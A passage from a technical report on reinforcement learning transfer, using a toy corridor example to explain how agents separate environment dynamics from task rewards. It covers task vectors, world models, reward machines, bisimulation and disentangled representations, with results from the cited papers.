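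The number of labelled samples needed depends mainly on how rare the reward is. If one state in 1,000 earns a reward, 1,000 independent samples will include no rewarded states 37% of the time, and the task vector will then be zero. With 3,000 samples, the risk falls to 5%. Zheng and colleagues used 100,000 labelled transitions for each new task, enough to include about 100 rewarded ones at this rate. They also gave high-reward samples extra weight, and on OGBench they labelled the samples with a "semi-sparse" reward instead of a plain success signal. We can therefore infer little from their scores about what an agent can do with a few hundred labels. If the reward is a formula, a program can label old data at almost no cost, but if a person has to judge each sample, 100,000 labels may cost more than training an ordinary agent on that task.

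The task vector also depends on where the labelled samples come from. In the corridor with rewards of 0.2 in cell 1 and 1 in cell 5, suppose FB was trained on evenly spread data, but 50 of 100 labelled samples come from cell 1 and only five from cell 5. The averaging formula gives $z_r=(0.5,0,0,0,0.25)$, as if cell 1 were worth twice as much as cell 5. From cell 3, the agent goes left and earns 1.62 instead of 8.1. Bagatella and colleagues find the task vector by linear regression, which would recover the rewards of 0.2 and 1 here because it fits the reward in each cell however often that cell appears. An FB agent needs labelled samples that match its training data, or weights that correct for the difference. In either case, a designer can split the labelled samples in half, compute a task vector from each half, and check whether the two policies behave the same way. If they don't, the agent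 needs more labels.

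## Building separate modules for the environment and the task

A designer can also separate the environment from the task by building a module for each. When the goal changes, only the task module needs replacing or retraining.

### Choosing a target and getting there

*Universal Agent for Disentangling Environments and Tasks* (Mao, Dong and Lim, 2018) divides the agent into two units. The environment-specific unit moves the agent from its current state to a target state, and the task-specific unit chooses the next target. In the corridor, if the agent were in cell 3 and the target were cell 1, the environment unit would output "left". If the reward moved from cell 5 to cell 1, the task unit would have to output "cell 1" instead of "cell 5", but the environment unit wouldn't need to change.

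Mao and colleagues report that their agent learned the two units independently in simulators and adapted to new tasks more efficiently than the leading methods of the time. That comparison predates universal successor features and forward-backward representations, so it doesn't show which approach is better now.

The environment unit performs goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the goal is an extra input to the policy or the value function. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, introduced a single value function $V(s,g)$ over states and goals. If the corridor agent earns 1 for each step in its goal cell $g$, then $V(s,g)=10\times0.9^{|s-g|}$ for all 25 pairs of cells. Schaul and colleagues learned such values by factoring them into a state vector and a goal vector. The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020)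 notes that the state vectors can be reused when only the goal changes. Forward-backward representations use a similar product to cover arbitrary rewards.

A designer can train such an agent by picking a random start and goal and penalising every step on which the agent has not reached the goal. According to *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), this works poorly because an agent that never succeeds gets the same penalty whatever it does. Hindsight experience replay reuses a failed attempt by replacing its goal with one the agent did reach. If the agent set out for cell 1 and ended up in cell 4, the recorded moves are a successful example of reaching cell 4. The moves remain valid because the corridor's dynamics don't depend on the goal. The same paper found that training on many goals can be easier than training on one, even if the designer only cares about one.

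The main drawback is the number of combinations of state and goal. Five cells give 25 pairs, but 1,000 cells give a million. *ReProHRL* (2023), which describes a navigation system for robots, notes that an agent sees only a small share of these pairs in training. The agent depends on the network to generalise correctly to the rest.

### Goals that are not single states

*Hindsight Experience Replay* treats a goal as a condition that a state either meets or doesn't, such as having a particular horizontal position, so many different states can satisfy the same goal. "Be in an odd-numbered cell" is a goal of this kind. "Reach cell 5 without passing through cell 4 twice" can't be expressed this way, because success depends on the route as well as the final state.

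Graded rewards cause a different problem. Suppose cell 1 gives 0.2 per step and cell 5 gives 1. A task unit that has only the rewards can't determine whether an agent in cell 1 should leave, because that also depends on how far away cell 5 is. It has to compare $0.2\times V(1,1)=2$ with $1\times V(1,5)=6.561$, and both $V$ values come from the environment unit. The modules therefore have to exchange these values as well as a target.

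The choice of target can also depend on the agent's body. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) uses a planner that proposes the next state and a policy that reaches it, and tests the approach on eight kinds of agents in BabyAI. One kind can't turn left, and another can also move diagonally. A next state that suits the second agent may be several moves away for the first, so the planner has to account for how each agent moves.

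### Keeping the transitions and replacing the reward

A world model predicts the next state, or features of it, from the current state and action. For the corridor, a complete world model is a table of 15 entries, one for each combination of cell and action. The task is a separate list of five rewards.

Suppose the reward moves from cell 5 to cell 2. The agent replaces the list $(0,0,0,0,1)$ with $(0,1,0,0,0)$ and leaves the 15 entries alone. It can then plan by value iteration. It sets every value to 0 and repeatedly updates each cell to its reward plus 0.9 times the best value among the cells it can reach next:

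| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 sweep | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 sweeps | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 sweeps | 1.71 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 0.81 | 0 |
| In the limit | 9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.29 |

After three sweeps, moving to the neighbouring cell with the highest value (or staying, in cell 2) is already the best policy everywhere. The agent found this policy without taking a step in the corridor. If the table included the side passage, the agent would find a reward at the end of it just as easily, even though none of its stored policies led there.

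Zhang, Satija and Pineau (2018), in *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning*, built a neural version called DDR. An encoder turns the state into features $z$. A forward model predicts the next features from $z$ and the action, an inverse model guesses the action from two successive sets of features, and a decoder reconstructs the state. The training objective adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{dec}}\left[(\hat s_t-s_t)^2+(\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1})^2\right]+\lambda_{\text{for}}(\hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1})^2+\lambda_{\text{inv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}.$$

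Hats mark predictions, the $\lambda$s are fixed weights, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ is the error in guessing the action. None of the terms involves reward, so the agent can train these parts on random movement. The designer then freezes the encoder and trains an actor and a critic on its features. A change in the reward requires retraining only the actor and critic, while a change in the dynamics also requires retraining the forward and inverse models. The encoder and decoder stay the same in both cases.

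Zhang and colleagues compared DDR with A3C, an older actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated bodies. They reversed the sign of the reward, made the joints denser and more damped, or did both. In this table, higher is better throughout (the signs of the reversed rewards are adjusted):

| Body and change | DDR | A3C, fine-tuned | A3C, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, reward | 86.3 | −0.6 | 4.6 |
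| Swimmer, dynamics | 66.9 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Swimmer, both | 65 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Ant, reward | 908 | 11.8 | −2.2 |
| Ant, dynamics | 793 | 50 | 35.2 |
| Ant, both | 366 | 50.8 | 3.5 |

The ant results are weak evidence about transfer, because A3C had hardly learned the original task either (24.3, against 508 for DDR). The swimmer is a fairer test, since A3C scored 55.4 on the original task, against 68 for DDR. But a high score on the reversed reward doesn't prove that the swimmer learned to go backwards, because the original reward penalizes effort and the reversed one therefore rewards wasted effort.

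Training everything at once, instead of training the encoder first, lowered DDR's score on the original task from 68 to 19.8 for the swimmer and from 508 to 54 for the ant. The inverse model was the most important part. The ant scored 80.5 without it and 281 without the forward model. Zhang and colleagues think the inverse model keeps the encoder from learning useless features. Predicting which action the agent took requires features that change when the agent acts.

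DDR was also tested with planning in a 10-by-10 maze with fixed walls. The agent pretrained on 25,000 short random sequences, then had to reach a goal in a new place. Before each move, it used the forward model to simulate all 64 sequences of three actions and chose the path with the highest average value. It learned much faster than A3C, even when the goal was in a room that had never contained one during pretraining. But the critic that scored these paths still had to learn the new goal from experience, so although DDR reuses its knowledge of the environment, it can't pursue a new goal immediately.

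More recent agents often attach a reward predictor to a larger world model. *CausalDreamer* (2026) does this and adds an output that imitates recorded actions but can't alter the shared model. Its tests include six altered versions of training tasks, with a different background, object or maze layout, and four new environments with their own dynamics and rewards. Except perhaps for those with changed objects, none of these tests changes only the reward in a familiar environment. A designer would need results from such a test before relying on a replaceable reward predictor.

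### Errors where the old task never led

The reward still influences the data even when it is left out of the training objective. An agent that has always walked from cell 3 to cell 5 has no record of cells 1 and 2. Duan, Mao and Zhu report in *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* that world models also struggle to predict transitions that run backward along recorded paths. An agent with plenty of data on walking right along a corridor may still make poor predictions about walking left.

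One wrong entry in the agent's model can ruin a plan. Suppose the old agent always stayed in cell 5 and never pushed against the wall there, and its model wrongly predicts that pushing would take it to cell 1. While the reward is in cell 5, the mistake is harmless because staying is better. If the reward moves to cell 1, the false shortcut looks like the fastest route from cells 4 and 5. From cell 4, the agent walks right, pushes against the wall forever and earns 0, when it could have earned 7.29 by going left. A planner searches for the most rewarding path its model allows, so it tends to find errors like this.

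An agent that keeps updating its model would notice that it had not moved and correct the entry. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, gives another reason to train the model and the policy separately. Training them together may encourage the model to predict overly optimistic states, which the policy then exploits. It still lists model errors as an important challenge when the two are separate.

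The best protection against mixing up the environment and the task is to have the agent explore before it has a goal. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests this. The agent first interacts with a grid to learn its rules, and only then receives a target picture of the grid and a mask showing which region has to match. An agent that had explored only the route to one place would probably fail.

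### Writing the environment module by hand

An agent doesn't have to learn physics that engineers already know. *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026) pairs a hand-built world model with a small learned policy. The model is a network of estimates, such as the positions of a robot and an object, connected by known rules of geometry and sensing. The task is a set of costs, such as the distance to the object. The system calculates how each motor command would change each cost. A command can affect a cost through several routes in the network, and each route gives a direction in which to move.

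Without learning, the controller follows the steepest of these directions and can get stuck. When two robot arms have to pass an object over an obstacle, the pull towards the object directly opposes the push away from the obstacle. The learned policy decides how much weight to give each direction and can also steer sideways, while the world model stays fixed during training.

Ten demonstrations per task were enough to train this policy. Engineers could add an obstacle to the model without retraining. On real robots, the handover succeeded in nine of ten attempts. In a task where robots hold doors open for one another, the version trained on rewards succeeded in all four attempts and the version trained on demonstrations in three. The one failure had also occurred in simulation, so Sebastián and colleagues could trace it to the task policy. Faults are hard to locate this way in an agent with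 a single network.

Networks trained end to end scored close to zero on all three of the study's tasks, but they had to learn the physics that the other system was given. The paper's theoretical argument has the same limitation. It compares kinds of agents by how well they fit the data and how many possibilities they have to consider. In the corridor, each of the table's 15 entries could be any of five cells, which allows $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, different tables. An agent that already knows the table only has to find out which of the five cells holds the reward. An agent that has to learn the table benefits much less from the separation alone, and Sebastián and colleagues leave that case to future work.

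The boundary between the environment and the task is sometimes unclear. For example, the best way for a robot to grip a hammer depends on the hammer's shape and weight, but also on whether the task is to drive a nail or hand the hammer to someone.

### Letting the reward back into the model

Some agents have to work out their task from the rewards they receive. A model that doesn't take rewards as input lacks information these agents need. Suppose the corridor's reward is in cell 1 or cell 5 with equal probability, and the agent can't see which. An agent that remembers only states and actions can do no better than pick an end and stay there, which earns 4.05 on average from cell 3. An agent that also remembers rewards can walk to cell 5, stay if it earns something, and otherwise walk back to cell 1. This earns 8.1 half the time and 5.31 the other half, an average of 6.71.

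Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general result. If an agent's policy ignores past rewards, its average return over all tasks equals its return in one environment with the average reward. They measure how much the tasks conflict in a state by

$$D(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M}\left[\max_a Q^*_{\mathcal M}(s,a)\right]-\max_a\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal M}\left[Q^*_{\mathcal M}(s,a)\right],$$

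where $\mathcal M$ is a task and $Q^*_{\mathcal M}$ gives the best achievable action values in it. In cell 3, the best action is worth 8.1 once the agent knows the task. Without that knowledge, going either way is worth $(8.1+6.561)/2\approx7.33$ on average, even if the agent finds out the task after one step. The conflict is therefore 0.77. It is 0 wherever one action is best for every task.

Task Aware Dreamer extends Dreamer, an agent that trains its actor and critic on sequences simulated by its world model. It adds past rewards to the model's memory and trains the model to identify which training task it is in. These changes made little difference when two tasks shared the same best actions: Dreamer scored 974, and the two versions of Task Aware Dreamer scored 999 and 983. When a simulated cheetah had to run or flip in either direction, Dreamer averaged 241 and the new versions averaged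 550 and 589.

The difference was largest when the cheetah had to run at target speeds it had not practised. Dreamer scored 250 on the four training speeds and 3 on the two new ones, while the better version of Task Aware Dreamer scored 937 and 910. The advantage was much less certain on a walking robot, where that version averaged 157 on new speeds with a standard deviation of 130.

Giving Dreamer past rewards without the task-identification objective also helped, so part of the gain comes from remembering past rewards. The method can't work if rewards are extremely rare, because the agent needs them to tell tasks apart. In the corridor, for example, it learns nothing about the task until it reaches an end.

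The drawback is a less modular agent, because the memory that helps predict the next state now also contains a guess about the task. The agent learned to make that guess by training on a particular set of rewards. If the designer can write down the new reward, it is simpler to give that reward to the planner and keep it out of the model.

### Writing the task in a formal language

For some instructions, the right action depends on what has already happened. "Visit cell 1, then stay in cell 5" requires an agent in cell 3 to go left at first and right later. A reward that depends only on the current cell cannot specify both.

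A reward machine solves this by adding a small memory to the task. The machine is a list of stages, with a rule for moving between them and a reward for each. This instruction needs two stages. In stage A, every cell gives 0, and entering cell 1 starts stage B. In stage B, each step in cell 5 gives 1. The agent plans over the ten pairs of cell and stage, and the corridor's 15 transitions don't change. From cell 3 in stage A, the best plan takes two steps left and four steps right, and has a value of $10\times0.9^6\approx5.31$.

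In temporal logic, the same instruction is the formula $F(c_1\wedge F\,G\,c_5)$, where $c_1$ means "in cell 1", $F$ means "at some point from now on" and $G$ means "always from now on". A program can translate many such formulas into machines with stages.

The vocabulary is the weak point, because someone has to define $c_1$ and $c_5$ and build detectors for them. If the detector for cell 1 also fires in cell 2, the agent turns round too early and still gets a perfect score. No formula can require the agent to avoid a wet floor if there is no symbol for one. The machines can also become large. A machine for visiting ten places in any order needs $2^{10}=1{,}024$ stages to track which places the agent has visited.

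A less demanding option is to have the state machine choose targets for a goal-conditioned policy. In *ReProHRL*, the high-level controller is a state machine that generates sub-goals for a low-level policy. But taking the fastest route to each sub-goal can make the whole task slower. Suppose the instruction is "collect a coin, then go to cell 5", the agent is in cell 2, and there are coins in cells 1 and 4. The task takes five steps if the agent collects the nearest coin, in cell 1, but only three if it collects the one in cell 4.

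Once tasks have a compact written form, a program can generate them as easily as it generates mazes. Many random pairings of a task and a maze will be useless, such as an instruction to fetch a green key in a maze without one. Earlier sections described the automatic design of training levels for a fixed goal. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends this approach to pairs of a task and a level.

### Planning on demand or having a policy ready

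Planning takes more computation per action than a goal-conditioned policy, which runs its network only once. Simulating every sequence of 20 moves in the corridor would mean checking $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. The sweeps above avoid this by storing a value for each state, but this is practical only when the number of states is manageable. A short search takes less computation but may not reach any reward. For example, a three-move search from cell 1 can't reach the reward in cell 5, so the agent needs a critic that already accounts for the new goal.

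Planning over skills shortens the search. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on Atari games to learn skills together with a model that predicts each skill's outcome without predicting the individual steps. With a skill for reaching each cell, the corridor agent would need to look only one skill ahead. The model then has to predict correctly whether the skill will succeed and where it leads.

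A ready-made policy may contain the same knowledge in a less accessible form. *General agents need world models*, a 2025 paper, proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. It also gives an algorithm for extracting an approximate model from the agent's policy. The corridor shows roughly why extracting a model is possible. If we tell a competent agent in cell 3 to be in cell 4 on the next step and it chooses "right", we learn that "right" leads from cell 3 to cell 4.

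The theorem applies only when the agent can observe the full state, and it doesn't cover agents that handle only a few familiar goals. A separate model still has the advantage that its predictions are easy to check. Before assigning a new goal, the designer can record some moves in places the old task never led to and compare them with the model's predictions.

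## Choosing which features to discard

A complete representation of the environment would include clouds, wallpaper and shadows, and a policy that depends on such details can fail when they change. Discarding them makes the policy more robust, just as an actor can benefit from encoding less information about the level. But a later goal may depend on a discarded feature.

### A lamp in the corridor

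Suppose the corridor has a lamp with a 10% chance of switching on or off at every step, whatever the agent does. Five cells and two lamp settings give ten states. When cell 5 always gives a reward, the lamp affects neither the reward nor where any move leads, so the agent can merge the lit and dark versions of each cell. The five merged states have the same values and best actions as the original ten.

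Merging also protects the agent when a discarded feature changes after training. If the lamp was off throughout training, an agent with ten separate values would have learned nothing about the five lit states, while an agent with merged states would act the same with the lamp on as with it off.

Now suppose cell 5 gives a reward only while the lamp is lit. The merged cell 5 can have only one reward, so it can't represent this difference, and the best estimate is the average, 0.5. This gives the cell a value of 5, but its true value is 6.786 with the lamp on and 3.214 with it off. The error does no harm, because the best policy is still to go to cell 5 and stay there.

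The agent loses reward only when the best action depends on the lamp, for example if cell 5 pays while it is lit and cell 4 pays while it is dark. These are the best returns for an agent that starts in cell 5, with the lamp equally likely to be on or off:

| Reward of 1 per step | Agent sees the lamp | Agent has discarded the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| In cell 5 | 10 | 10 |
| In cell 5 while lit | 5 | 5 |
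| In cell 5 while lit, in cell 4 while dark | 8.6 | 5 |

The agent earns 8.6 by always moving to the cell that currently gives reward, which is still the right one on the next step 90% of the time. Without the lamp, the agent chooses the right cell only half the time.

### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation is a precise rule for merging states. Two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ are bisimilar if every action $a$ gives the same reward in both and leads to each group $G$ of merged states with the same probability:

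$$R(s_i,a)=R(s_j,a),\qquad P(G\mid s_i,a)=P(G\mid s_j,a).$$

If cell 5 always gives a reward, its lit and dark versions meet both conditions. If it gives a reward only when lit, they fail the first condition. The two versions of cell 4 then fail the second, because moving right reaches the rewarded state with probability 0.9 from one and 0.1 from the other. The same argument applies to cells 3, 2 and 1, so none of the ten states can be merged. Only the reward differs between the two cases, not the dynamics, so the result of bisimulation depends on the task as well as the environment.

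Bisimulation keeps more than a critic needs. With the reward in cell 3, a critic can merge cells 2 and 4. They aren't bisimilar, though, because moving right reaches the reward from cell 2 but leads away from it from cell 4. In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2019) call the critic's kind of representation value-predictive. It depends on a particular policy, whereas a reward-predictive representation contains enough information to predict the rewards of any sequence of actions. In the corridor, the five merged states that bisimulation produces for a reward in cell 5 also work for a reward in any other cell, and fail only when the new reward depends on the lamp.

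Exact bisimulation is impractical when states are continuous, because the slightest difference in reward or dynamics prevents a merge. A bisimulation metric measures how different two states are instead:

$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\left[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)|+c\,W(P_i^a,P_j^a;d)\right].$$

Here $P_i^a$ gives the probabilities of the next states after action $a$ in $s_i$. Turning one set of probabilities into the other means moving probability between states, and $W$ is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance $d$ between the states. The constant $c$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts.

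With $c=0.9$, the distance $d$ between the lit and dark versions of cell 5 is 0 when the cell always gives a reward and about 0.357 when it gives one only while lit. If $c$ is at least as large as the discount, the best achievable values of two states differ by at most $d/(1-c)$. When the cell gives a reward only while lit, this bound is 3.57, which is exactly the difference between the true values of the two versions.

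### Learning the distances from images

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained a network to reproduce such distances from images. Their method, deep bisimulation for control, takes pairs of recorded transitions and minimises

$$\left(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma W_2(\hat P_i,\hat P_j)\right)^2,$$

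where $z_i$ is the list of features for observation $i$, $r_i$ is the reward, and $\hat P_i$ is a learned prediction of the next features. $W_2$ is a version of $W$ that is easy to calculate for the bell-shaped predictions the model makes. The network never has to reconstruct the image, so nothing in this objective encourages it to keep the clouds.

The tests of deep bisimulation used simulated bodies with three kinds of background: plain, moving coloured circles, and natural videos. A method that learned by reconstructing images generally did best on plain backgrounds, but deep bisimulation did substantially better than the alternatives on videos.

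In a highway simulator, it drove an average of 179 metres per episode after 100,000 training steps. An agent that learned directly from the images averaged 123 metres, and DeepMDP, a related method, averaged 107. However, DeepMDP's crashes were milder, and each method had only three training runs. The comparison is also with the methods of 2020, so it is mainly of historical interest.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze an encoder trained on walking and used it to train new policies for standing and running. They report that its features were sufficient for the new goals. They explain that the encoder keeps everything that influences the reward, directly or through later states, so it is useful for any new reward that depends on some of the same things. But they say features learned for walking would not help a robot pick up objects, because the encoder would have learned to ignore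 the objects.

Even this guarantee is weaker than it seems, because the deep version compares what happens under the agent's own policy, not under every action. With the reward in cell 3, the best policy earns nothing in cells 2 and 4 and moves from either one to cell 3, so the distance between them is 0. The deep version can therefore merge them, as a critic can, and its features would be inadequate if the reward moved to cell 5, even though both rewards depend only on position. Zhang and colleagues also train the encoder on the critic's errors, which works against this merge because the critic has to score each action separately.

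### Reusing merged states

In *Transfer with Model Features in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2018) tested whether merging states still works when both rewards and dynamics change. They generated a random problem with 50 states in five groups, and their algorithm learned which states belonged together. They then generated 20 new problems with the same groups but different rewards and transitions. The algorithm kept the features it had learned and needed to relearn only the rewards and successor features of the groups.

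The predicted values had low errors on a scale from 0 to 10. When Lehnert and Littman moved one random state to a different group in each new problem, the errors rose, but most stayed below 2. The experiment measured the predictions, not how well an agent acted on them. The new problems were also designed to share the old groups, and a real goal may not share them. For example, a reward that depends on the lamp would split all five groups in the corridor.

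*Reward-Predictive Clustering* (Lehnert, Frank and Littman, 2022) adapted the idea to deep networks. Its algorithm puts every state in one group, splits the group by immediate reward, and then keeps splitting by successor features until the groups stop changing. In a 4-by-4 grid where only the right-hand column gives reward, it ends with one group per column. An agent that uses these groups can distinguish columns but not rows, so it couldn't pursue a goal in the top row. Lehnert and colleagues accept that if a later task needs other information, the agent has to go back to its original observations and learn a new representation.

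### Separating features without using the reward

If the reward causes the problem, a designer can train the encoder before there is one. Higgins, Pal and colleagues (2017), in *DARLA*, did this with a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image $x$ into features $z$ and reconstructs the image from them. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right).$$

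The first term is higher when the reconstruction is accurate. The second penalises the network when its features $q(z\mid x)$ differ from a simple fixed distribution $p(z)$, which limits how much information the features carry. A large $\beta$ tends to produce disentangled features, where each feature responds to a different thing, such as wall colour or object type. Higgins and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its features.

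In a 3D game, the agent earned reward for collecting cans and balloons and lost reward for touching hats and cakes. During policy training, cans and hats appeared only in a green room, and in the test they appeared in a pink one. The encoder had already been trained on every object in both rooms. In other tests, a robot arm had to reach for an object despite new colours and camera angles, or after moving from simulation to reality.

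DARLA outperformed the comparison agents in most of these tests. Higgins and colleagues report the median gain as 270.3% in one place and 2.7 times in another, which may not be equivalent. The goal stayed the same throughout, so the results are evidence that DARLA is robust to changes in appearance, but not that it can be reused for new goals.

DARLA's encoder also discarded objects the task needed. In the 3D game, the $\beta$ required for disentangling made them disappear from the reconstructions, probably because they covered so few pixels. Higgins and colleagues solved this by comparing images using another network's features instead of pixel by pixel. An encoder trained without rewards can therefore lose a small lamp too, for reasons unrelated to any goal.

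Later methods relax some of DARLA's assumptions. *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, an overview by researchers who developed two of these methods, describes one that uses the order of images in time and another that handles features that are correlated in training. The tests it reports changed colours, or the link between colour and the controlled object, but the goal again stayed the same.

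*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) replaces the reward in bisimulation with information about what the agent's actions control. This removes the dependence on a particular reward, but an encoder that kept only controllable features would drop the lamp, since no action affects it. In a self-driving car, it would also drop traffic lights, which the car can't control but has to obey.

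### Separating the body from its surroundings

A robot's designers usually know what the robot looks like. *Efficient RL via Disentangled Environment and Agent Representations* (Gmelin, Bahl and colleagues, 2023) introduces Structured Environment-Agent Representations (SEAR), which uses this knowledge to split the features into two parts. One part has to reproduce a mask, an image that marks which pixels belong to the robot, and the other has to reproduce the whole image. In this report, the environment includes both the robot's body and its surroundings, so SEAR divides the environment in two and doesn't separate it from the task.

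Gmelin and colleagues tested SEAR in 18 simulated environments with five kinds of robot. It generally matched or beat the other methods, including on two tasks where a random picture in the background changed only the appearance. They also tested changes of goal by training agents on ten tasks with a robot arm, then training them further on eight tasks, seven of which were new. The eighth had been in the original set, but the agents had failed to learn it. SEAR beat the alternatives on many of the eight and matched the best alternative on the rest.

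This is the most relevant result among the reward-free splits, but the agents needed more training for each new goal, and SEAR's encoder also learned from the critic. Gmelin and colleagues do not determine whether the features transferred better or SEAR learns single tasks faster. When trained on 50 tasks together, SEAR did no better than the baselines.

*DEAR* (Pore, Muradore and Dall'Alba, 2024) keeps the mask but drops the reconstruction of the whole image, and instead penalises overlap between the features of the body and those of the surroundings. The paper reports that this method needed at least 25% less experience than SEAR on three control tasks with changing backgrounds. On two kitchen tasks, it improved on other methods by about 10%. The penalty had no benefit without the mask, so knowing the robot's shape seems to matter more than separating the two sets of features.

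Dropping the reconstruction may make DEAR's features harder to reuse. SEAR has to encode the lamp, at least roughly, to redraw the image. DEAR's features of the surroundings don't have to include anything the critic doesn't use, so they could leave out a lamp that doesn't affect the current reward. Pore and colleagues didn't test new goals, which they list as one of the study's limitations.

### A rule for discarding features

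A designer should discard only what no goal in the intended family depends on. Designers can apply this rule with bisimulation by comparing states on every reward in the family instead of just one. If the family has a separate reward for each of the five cells, the lit and dark versions still merge. Adding the reward given in cell 5 only while lit keeps them separate. If every reward is a weighted sum of known features, as with successor features, comparing those features is enough.

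A goal can depend on a feature indirectly, so checking the reward functions is not enough to decide which features to discard. Suppose a door between cells 3 and 4 opens only while the lamp is lit. No reward for being in a cell depends on the lamp, but an agent in cell 3 needs to know whether the lamp is lit to predict whether moving right will work. Bisimulation's second condition covers this case.

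For a trained encoder, a designer can check the rule in three steps:

1. Make pairs of observations that differ in one feature only, such as cell 5 with the lamp on and off. If the encoder gives both nearly the same output, it has discarded that feature.
2. For each discarded feature, compare the rewards of the two observations under every goal in the family, and check whether any action leads to different results.
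3. Where something differs, train an agent for that goal on the frozen encoder and another on the full observations, and compare their returns.

The third step matters because a difference in reward doesn't always cost the agent anything. Lehnert and Littman's 2018 paper offers a bound that can help decide which goals to test. The error in predicted values is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\varepsilon_\psi(1+\gamma)\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

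where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the predicted reward, $\varepsilon_\psi$ is the largest error in the successor features' recursive equation, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in the merged model. When cell 5 pays only while lit, the merged corridor has $\varepsilon_r=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_\psi=0$, so the bound is 5. The actual error is about 1.8, and the agent loses no reward. A bound near 0 shows that the predictions are safe, while a large one is only a reason to run the test.

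When future goals are unknown, keeping a broad encoder and discarding features in a later, task-specific layer is safer. Varying irrelevant details during training, such as scenery or, for language models, irrelevant text, can also teach the policy to ignore them. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) has a suitable structure, in which a world model computes features that still contain irrelevant details and a second encoder, trained with a bisimulation objective, compresses them for planning. This objective compares states under a particular policy, so a new goal may require a new second encoder. The designer could train one without replacing the first encoder, provided the first has kept the features the new goal needs.

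## Adapting when the environment and the goal both change

When an agent's usual behavior stops earning reward, the environment may have changed, or the goal, or both. Even an agent with all the right features has to find out which before it knows what to relearn.

### Two explanations for the same rewards

Suppose the corridor agent always starts in cell 3 but can't see its position. It has learned to press "right" twice to reach the reward in cell 5. One day, pressing "right" twice earns nothing, but pressing "left" twice earns the reward. Someone may have reversed the controls and left the reward in cell 5, or the reward may have moved to cell 1 with the controls unchanged.

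No amount of further experience from this starting cell will settle the question. Whatever the agent presses, its position under reversed controls mirrors its position under normal ones. A reward in cell 5 therefore arrives at exactly the same steps as a reward in cell 1 would in the other case. (From cell 4 the timing would differ, because cell 5 is one step away and cell 1 is three.)

For now the agent should keep pressing "left" in either case, so the confusion does no harm until the next change. If an engineer then sets the controls to normal, the agent has to switch to "right" if the controls were reversed, but should keep pressing "left" if they were already normal.

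An agent that can see its position can tell after one step, before it has received any reward, whether its controls are reversed. From cell 3, "left" takes it to cell 2 if the controls are normal and to cell 4 if they are reversed.

### Dynamics from transitions, goals from rewards

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let $c_d$ stand for the unknown dynamics, $c_r$ for the unknown reward function and $H$ for everything the agent has seen and done. At each step, the agent picks an action, the dynamics produce the next state, and the reward function produces a reward. The agent picks its actions from $H$ alone, so its choices carry no extra evidence and drop out. If $c_d$ and $c_r$ vary independently, what remains splits in two:

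$$p(c_d,c_r\mid H)\propto\left[p(c_d)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,c_d)\right]\left[p(c_r)\prod_t p(r_t\mid s_t,c_r)\right].$$

The left bracket contains only transitions and the right bracket contains only rewards, so an agent should infer the dynamics from how states follow one another and the goal from the rewards it receives in each state.

Suppose the controls are either normal or reversed, the reward is in either cell 1 or cell 5, and all four combinations are equally likely. The agent presses "right" in cell 3 and lands in cell 2, so it learns that the controls are reversed but not where the reward is. It presses "right" again and reaches cell 1, where it finds out whether the reward is there or in cell 5.

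Grigsby and colleagues use a test environment called Wind that has the same structure. The agent steers a point across a plane towards an unmarked goal while a hidden wind pushes the point. The agent can detect the wind only by comparing its commands with the point's movement, and the goal only through reward.

The split requires the agent to see the state. Otherwise, the agent must average over the positions it might be in. Those positions depend on the dynamics, so the reward bracket also depends on $c_d$, which recreates the blind agent's problem. The split also requires the dynamics and the goal to vary independently, or the agent may learn to infer one from the other.

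An agent with a world model and a reward predictor can use their errors to judge whether the environment or the goal has changed. If its predictions of the next state suddenly get worse, the environment has probably changed. If only its reward predictions get worse, the goal probably has. But this test can mislead an agent that has discarded a relevant feature. For example, if cell 5 gives a reward only while a lamp is lit, an agent that ignores the lamp sees the reward come and go and may conclude that the goal keeps changing.

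The alarm can also detect a change only if the agent's actions reveal it. An agent that keeps choosing "stay" in cell 5 will never notice that someone has reversed "left" and "right". It will notice at once if the reward disappears, but it has to search for its new location.

If an agent has no way to infer the dynamics, its good performance in one environment may not carry over to another at all. *Fast Adaptation via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions* (2020) trained a separate PPO policy to convergence in each of a family of simulated environments, including one where wind pushes a four-legged robot. Any of these policies could fail drastically when tested in the other environments.

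### One embedding for the environment and one for the task

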